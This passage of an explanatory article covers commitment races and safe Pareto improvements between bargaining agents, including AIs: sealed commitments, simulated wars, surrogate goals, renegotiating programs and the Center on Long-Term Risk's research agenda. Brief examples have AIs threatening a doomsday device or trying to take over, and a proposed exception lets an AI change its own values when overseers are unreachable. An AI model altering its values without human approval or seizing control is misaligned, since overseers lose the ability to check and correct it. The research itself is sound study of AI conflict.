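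Without the seal, A could announce on day 3 that it would never withdraw, and the parties would race to make that announcement instead. The rules therefore allow anyone who learns a decision early to cancel the commitment. The strongest argument for the protocol is that it tells both parties an order that neither could see before. Only the later party can make its decision conditional, so both can expect the later party to give way. The delay also gives them time to find an arrangement that is better for both, and another rule lets A withdraw on condition that B carries it out.

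The parties will still race to publish first, and the winner may gain more than before. If A publishes first and can count on B to withdraw, A has no reason to stop at 60 and could demand 90. B might also refuse to withdraw, either because it hopes A will back down or because it wants a reputation for ruthlessness.

The greatest difficulty is ensuring that nobody can make a binding commitment outside the system. If A can, the tentative period restrains only B. B would have to establish that no other agent or device could commit A, which is the hardest claim a counterparty has to verify. A could even have a trusted agent seal the decision on its behalf, then announce what the decision was. The designers hope people will use the system because everybody else does. It would be easiest to introduce before anyone knows who will have the advantage, since a party that can already commit faster than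 the rest would have little reason to join.

### Leaving the problem to more capable agents

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is optimistic that artificial superintelligence (ASI) can solve the problem, and disputes that the parties are under time pressure. A party has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can decide when to read. It can therefore keep itself from looking while it thinks, and choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's. The only other limit is that it must not think so much that the other can no longer work out what it decided. Very simple agents win in thought experiments because everyone can see that they won't back down, but the essay argues that real agents of this kind would have little power unless somebody more intelligent had built them, in which case the builder would be the real opponent.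 Two intelligent parties who know all this would both ask for about half.

Kokotajlo had already replied to a similar objection by arguing that the pressure to commit early acts on an AI while it is still immature, so it may bind itself before it is wise enough to choose well. DiGiovanni adds that being good at other problems doesn't guarantee being good at this one, and that human developers could build bad commitments into an AI before it has a say. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of preventing the Cuban missile crisis. When many agreements are efficient and the two sides prefer different ones, they can't work out which to pick just by being more skilled.

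Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly hopeful. People handle such conflicts imperfectly but well enough for societies to function, and he expects AIs to do better. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile parties might commit to until it has found a sound way to bargain. This is sensible if the AI can do it, but AIs that learn from or defer to people may be no better at it than people are.

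The optimistic essay's author soon had doubts as well. On 13 April 2025, a day after publication, the author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, but worried that a party deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately. A more serious problem emerged three days later. Suppose B refuses every demand above 50, except from parties that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. When such a party demands 60, B gets 40 instead of nothing, and the exception seems to encourage nobody, because it excludes anyone who responds to it. But a party that binds itself to 60 in ignorance now gets 60, while a better-informed one gets 50. This again gives parties a reason to commit blindly, and the race may return. The author fell back on a more modest claim, that if both parties race and their demands overlap a little, well-designed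 commitments can prevent a disaster.

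## Limiting the loss when commitments clash

Parties that can't rule out incompatible demands can still decide in advance to limit the harm from a clash. Each keeps its demand, but they replace the most destructive outcome with a milder one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

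### Keeping the demands and changing the damage

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. If both commissions send troops to claim the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one commission sends troops, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1.

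The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home and to decide only whether to send the country's leader to claim the desert. It also rewards the commission as if a clash between two unarmed leaders were a war:

| | Commissions' rewards | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|
| **Both claim the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
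| **Only Aliceland claims it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia claims it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither claims it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both send leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes stay the same. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

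This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies were. In the general version that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, let s be any pair of strategies the parties might have chosen, f(s) the pair after the change, and u the payoffs. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every s,

u_A(f(s)) ≥ u_A(s) and u_B(f(s)) ≥ u_B(s),

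and at least one party does strictly better for some s. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original definition is about delegates. The delegates play a changed game in place of the original one, and each party must be certain to do at least as well as it would have done.

An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on than a safe Pareto improvement. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects to get 2, and no division of the desert satisfies both. A safe Pareto improvement replaces every possible outcome with one that is at least as good for both countries, so each can accept the change whatever it expects to happen and whatever share it considers fair.

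The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a commission that knows no soldiers will die may become bolder even if its pay gives it no reason to. Oesterheld has also pointed out that although the change is safe compared with handing the original game to the delegates, this doesn't show that the parties should prefer it to some unrelated strategy.

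### Accepting the result of a simulated war

Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 units, and each can either demand 60 or settle for what the other leaves. If both settle, they split the territory evenly. If both demand 60, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning all the territory. Each side also loses 100 units by fighting, so each side's expected payoff from war is 50 − 100 = −50. They could agree to simulate the war instead.

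1. Each party makes the demand it would have made without the agreement.
2. If the demands are compatible, the parties divide the territory accordingly.
3. If the demands clash, the parties enter their forces and plans into a simulation that both have inspected.
4. The winner of the simulation takes the territory, and nobody fights.

Suppose each side still has to build its forces and open them to inspection, which reduces its payoff by 30 units. A clash then gives each side 50 − 30 = 20. If both demand 60, each expects 20 instead of −50, without having to lower its demand or admit that it was too high.

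If both sides know the odds of winning a war, a lottery with the same odds is simpler than a simulation of the war. A simulation can help when they disagree about the odds, but they have to agree on how to run it. In either case, the parties must bind themselves to the result before they learn it.

Parties can benefit from making a clash less damaging, even if some conflict remains. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep both demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to take over without using the device. Both prefer that outcome to doomsday, though it is still bad.

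### Giving a successor a surrogate goal

A party can also deflect threats onto something it doesn't value. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In the earlier extortion example, A demands 30 units and would lose 20 by destroying something worth 100 to B. Suppose that thing is B's factory, and B's policy is to pay half the time. B can protect the factory as follows.

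1. B builds a successor to bargain on its behalf. The successor has all of B's goals and one more, which is to keep a certain worthless statue standing.
2. The successor cares about the statue as much as the factory, or very slightly more.
3. B lets A verify the successor's goals.
4. A threatens the statue instead of the factory, and the successor pays as often as before.
5. When the successor refuses, A knocks down the statue, and B loses nothing it originally cared about.

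If knocking down the statue costs A 18 units, the threats compare like this:

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens the factory** | 5 | −65 |
| **A threatens the statue** | 6 | −15 |

B still pays half the time, so A has little reason to change its demand, but B no longer loses the factory.

The successor must be about as willing to give in to threats against the statue as to threats against the factory. If it cared less about the statue, A would go back to threatening the factory, and if it cared much more, A could demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the required policy "concession-equivalent", meaning that the successor gives in to a threat against the statue as often as it would to an equally credible threat against the factory that would be slightly worse for A to carry out. B could adopt such a policy without otherwise changing the successor's goals.

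A surrogate can also attract new threats if an attacker would lose too little by destroying it. An extortionist that would lose 40 units by destroying the factory expects to lose 5 by threatening it, and so leaves B alone. If the same extortionist would lose only 18 by destroying the statue, it expects to gain 6 by threatening it. B should therefore choose a surrogate so that an attacker would lose about as much by destroying it as by destroying what B wants to protect.

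Only B has to change anything here, so Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of change unilateral. They give an example with two robots that share a resource. The first robot does better by stealing as much as it can, so the second wastes effort on guarding the resource. They also disagree about which of two projects to work on. If the first robot's owner forbids it to steal, the second can stop guarding, but the first robot's payoffs from the two projects would also change, which might affect which project they choose. The owner therefore also changes the first robot's goals to keep the structure of that choice the same.

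According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, an owner with this power has reason to be considerate instead of binding the robot to the project the owner prefers, because the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off. People often retaliate when they receive a low offer in the ultimatum game.

### Programs that renegotiate

A change that would benefit everyone doesn't help if each party, choosing alone, would rather not adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when parties in a program game would each choose to adopt such a change. These parties may be mistaken about each other, like the two principals whose assistants insisted on different meeting slots. The researchers propose programs that renegotiate after a clash.

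1. Each program contains a default, which is the program its author would otherwise have submitted.
2. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the program runs its default.
3. If the other program does, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
4. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out.
5. Otherwise, they do what the defaults would have done.

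In the meeting example, both programs could propose the third slot after any clash, so that each principal would get 1 instead of nothing.

A party loses nothing by adding these steps, as long as the other program responds to the new version as it would have responded to the default. Either the programs agree on an improvement, or the party gets the outcome its default would have produced.

The programs still have to propose the same improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both parties. The parties need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they could reach the same results under any other rule by proposing different sets.

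Their main theorem gives conditions under which each party is willing to use a certain kind of program. If both do, each is guaranteed at least its worst payoff on the Pareto frontier, which is what it would get by conceding everything. In the meeting example, the guarantee is 1 for each principal. In the territorial dispute, a party that hands over all 100 units gets 0, so the guarantee raises the value of a clash from −50 to 0.

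However, the theorem doesn't help in the 100-unit bargain from the opening section. It protects parties only from conflicts that are worse for them than conceding everything, and a clash in that bargain gives each party 0, the same as it would get by conceding everything.

### How the proof works

Suppose A and B have each submitted a program that demands 60, and without a further change they would fight and get −50 each. The question in the proof is whether A would want to add outcomes to the set it accepts.

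1. A's program reads B's and works out that the result would otherwise be −50 for each party.
2. It adds every outcome that gives B exactly 0 and A at least 0.
3. If B's set contains none of these outcomes, the parties fight as before and A has lost nothing.
4. If B's set does contain one, the parties avoid the war and A is better off.
5. B has no reason to respond by bargaining harder, because A has offered it no more than it would get by conceding everything.
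6. By the same reasoning, B's program adds every outcome that gives A exactly 0 and B at least 0.
7. Both sets now contain the outcome in which each party gets 0, so neither gets less than that.

A's program must make its offer depend on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose B might have accepted a fallback worth 10 to A and −20 to B. If A's set always included an outcome worth 0 to both, the rule might choose it, leaving A 10 units worse off. A can avoid this by first working out the result without any added outcomes, then adding them only when they help.

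The proof therefore uses inspection to establish how programs would have responded to one another, including programs that nobody has submitted. Each program must be able to determine what the two defaults would have done and what the other side would have accepted from an unextended program. Each party must also be confident that the other isn't demanding more because it expects to renegotiate.

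DiGiovanni and colleagues need several assumptions to show that each party will choose such a program:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each party knows all the payoffs and can read the other's program | A party can't tell what counts as an improvement |
| Every commitment is credible, and the programs always finish | The loser could ignore the fallback and fight |
| The parties commit independently | One party's offer could encourage the other to demand more |
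| Nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate | A could lose a concession that its default would have won |
| Nobody responds to the extra outcomes by withdrawing better ones | A could lose a fallback it preferred |
| If the parties add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current choice, the rule's new choice is no worse for either | A larger overlap could hurt a party |
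| A party that is indifferent accepts more outcomes | Neither party may bother to add the fallback |
| The parties can reach intermediate outcomes, for example with a shared lottery | The fallback they need may not exist |

Independence here depends partly on what the parties believe. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each party must think that its own choice provides almost no evidence about the other's, or must ignore any evidence it does provide. The commitment race in the previous section violates this assumption if one party can influence the other by announcing its commitment. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold when the parties commit at different times, but it has yet to check this precisely.

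Fallbacks better than the guarantee are harder to justify. If A demanded 90 and offered B a fallback worth 20, B would rather clash than concede and get 10, so A has a reason not to offer that fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under some beliefs, parties won't go beyond the guarantee. The simulated war worth 20 to each side is therefore an improvement they could agree to, but neither is sure to choose it independently.

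The published program also has a flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out. It makes its extra offer to any program that uses this kind of renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive. Suppose B would have accepted a fallback worth 5 to itself and 20 to A, because holding out risked a war worth −50 to B. Once A guarantees B a result of 0, B risks losing only 5 by holding out for more, instead of 55. The likely remedy is for A to make the offer only if B hasn't bargained harder because of it, but the Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't yet confirmed that the proof works with this change.

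### When a cheaper clash invites higher demands

If a clash costs less, a party may risk it more often. In the territorial dispute, suppose each side randomises just enough to leave the other indifferent between demanding 60 and settling. These are the results with a real war, and with a simulated war worth 20 to each side:

| | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
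| **Real war** | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| **Simulated war, same demands** | 10% | 1% | 49.7 |
| **Simulated war, demands adjust** | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |

If the parties keep their original demands, the simulated war helps both. If they adjust their demands, they clash more often, which outweighs the smaller loss from each clash and leaves both worse off than when they faced a real war. This is consistent with the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which holds the parties' original strategies fixed, but the arrangement can affect which strategies they choose.

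The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two possible conditions on how a party sets its demands. Under one of them, participation independence, A makes the same demand it would have made if B had refused to take part. B then has no reason to refuse, since refusing wouldn't make A's demand any smaller. The programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues satisfy this condition, because the parties choose them independently and each program keeps its default demand whether or not the other program renegotiates.

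Foreknowledge independence is stricter than participation independence. It requires A to make the same demand it would have made if it had known, before deciding, that B would refuse to take part. Suppose A expects a simulated war to be available and so raises its chance of demanding 60 from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. If A keeps to 33 per cent whether or not B takes part, it satisfies participation independence. It still violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have stayed at 10 per cent if it had known that B would refuse.

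The Center considers the argument for this second condition less clear, but a possible argument follows from the numbers above. Once A has settled on its higher chance, B gains nothing by refusing the simulation. But if A had known from the start that B would refuse, they would have played the original game, in which any war is real, and B would have expected 49 instead of 46.7. B may therefore want to rule out the simulation early and make sure that A knows. The Center also notes that a party that satisfies foreknowledge independence won't make conflict more likely if the others refuse.

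B might also stay out and bargain harder against anyone willing to take part. The Center proposes that A offer the fallback only to parties that don't do this, so that B would lose the benefit it was trying to exploit. This assumes that B sets its demand using detailed information about A's policy. But B may avoid such information for fear of being exploited, and look only at whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all. In that case, A's condition may not influence B.

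Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a way to leave the parties' incentives unchanged. In the territorial dispute, A and B agree that after a clash they will split the territory evenly and each pay 100 units to an outsider. Each ends up with −50, just as in a war, so neither has a new reason to demand 60. Before they bargain, they sell the outsider the right to receive the 200 units. If the outsider thinks a clash has a 1 per cent chance, the right is worth 2 units, and A and B gain 1 each whether or not they clash. Each then expects 50 instead of 49.

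The outsider must have no way to influence the bargain, because it would profit from provoking a clash. A and B must not commit to aggressive strategies before the sale to raise the price, and they should not learn the price until they have finished bargaining, since it might change what they expect of each other. The scheme works only for parties whose losses can be matched by a payment of money, and they must be able to pay it.

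### When the parties want different improvements

The parties may agree that war is wasteful but insist on different replacements for it. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A accepts only a lottery that gives it the same chance of getting the territory as a war would, while B accepts only a lottery that gives each side an even chance. If neither accepts the other's lottery, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

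The theorem solves part of the problem, because parties that propose sets of outcomes can agree on a minimum without agreeing on the best improvement. Armstrong made a related suggestion, that each party should get what the other considers fair for it, but DiGiovanni and colleagues also show when each party would choose to take part. The parties still have to bargain over improvements above the minimum, though they have less to lose.

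Having more ways to improve on a clash can make it harder to choose one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. They let the parties play a symbolic version of each game and commit to act on its result. When the parties could also pay each other, safe Pareto improvements existed much more often and brought larger gains. But payments tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, since the parties could use them to shift gains between themselves. Random payoffs are a crude guide to real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than how often each one worked.

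### Early commitments that rule out improvements

A party can also rule out these improvements before anyone proposes them. If A has irrevocably committed to wage a real war whenever B refuses its demand, A can no longer accept the result of a simulation instead. An early choice can also remove the other side's incentive to take part, for example if A demands more because it expects a clash to do little damage.

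Surrogate goals may be especially sensitive to timing. If B gives its successor the surrogate goal first, the successor sets its demands knowing that it will care if someone carries out a threat. If B instead sets the demands after deciding to deflect all threats, it may demand more because it has nothing at stake. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, B may therefore need to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, particularly if foreknowledge independence is necessary.

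Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. Suppose they forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve a change. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach its overseers, and expects this to add little risk. But the exception would let an AI change its values when nobody could check the change, so developers would have to define a surrogate goal carefully.

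The Center's 2026 agenda includes possibly writing a checklist of choices that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, and making the case to AI companies for keeping the option open where this is easy. The Center also acknowledges that training AIs to be wary of all commitments could backfire by delaying the commitments that make such improvements possible.

The Center also plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand what makes an improvement safe, or express too much confidence about unsettled theory. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. So far, the Center has found current models "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning" about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. It calls this finding anecdotal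 and expects that the range of tasks models can help with may grow quickly. One intervention it plans to try is giving models good explanations of safe Pareto improvements before they negotiate.
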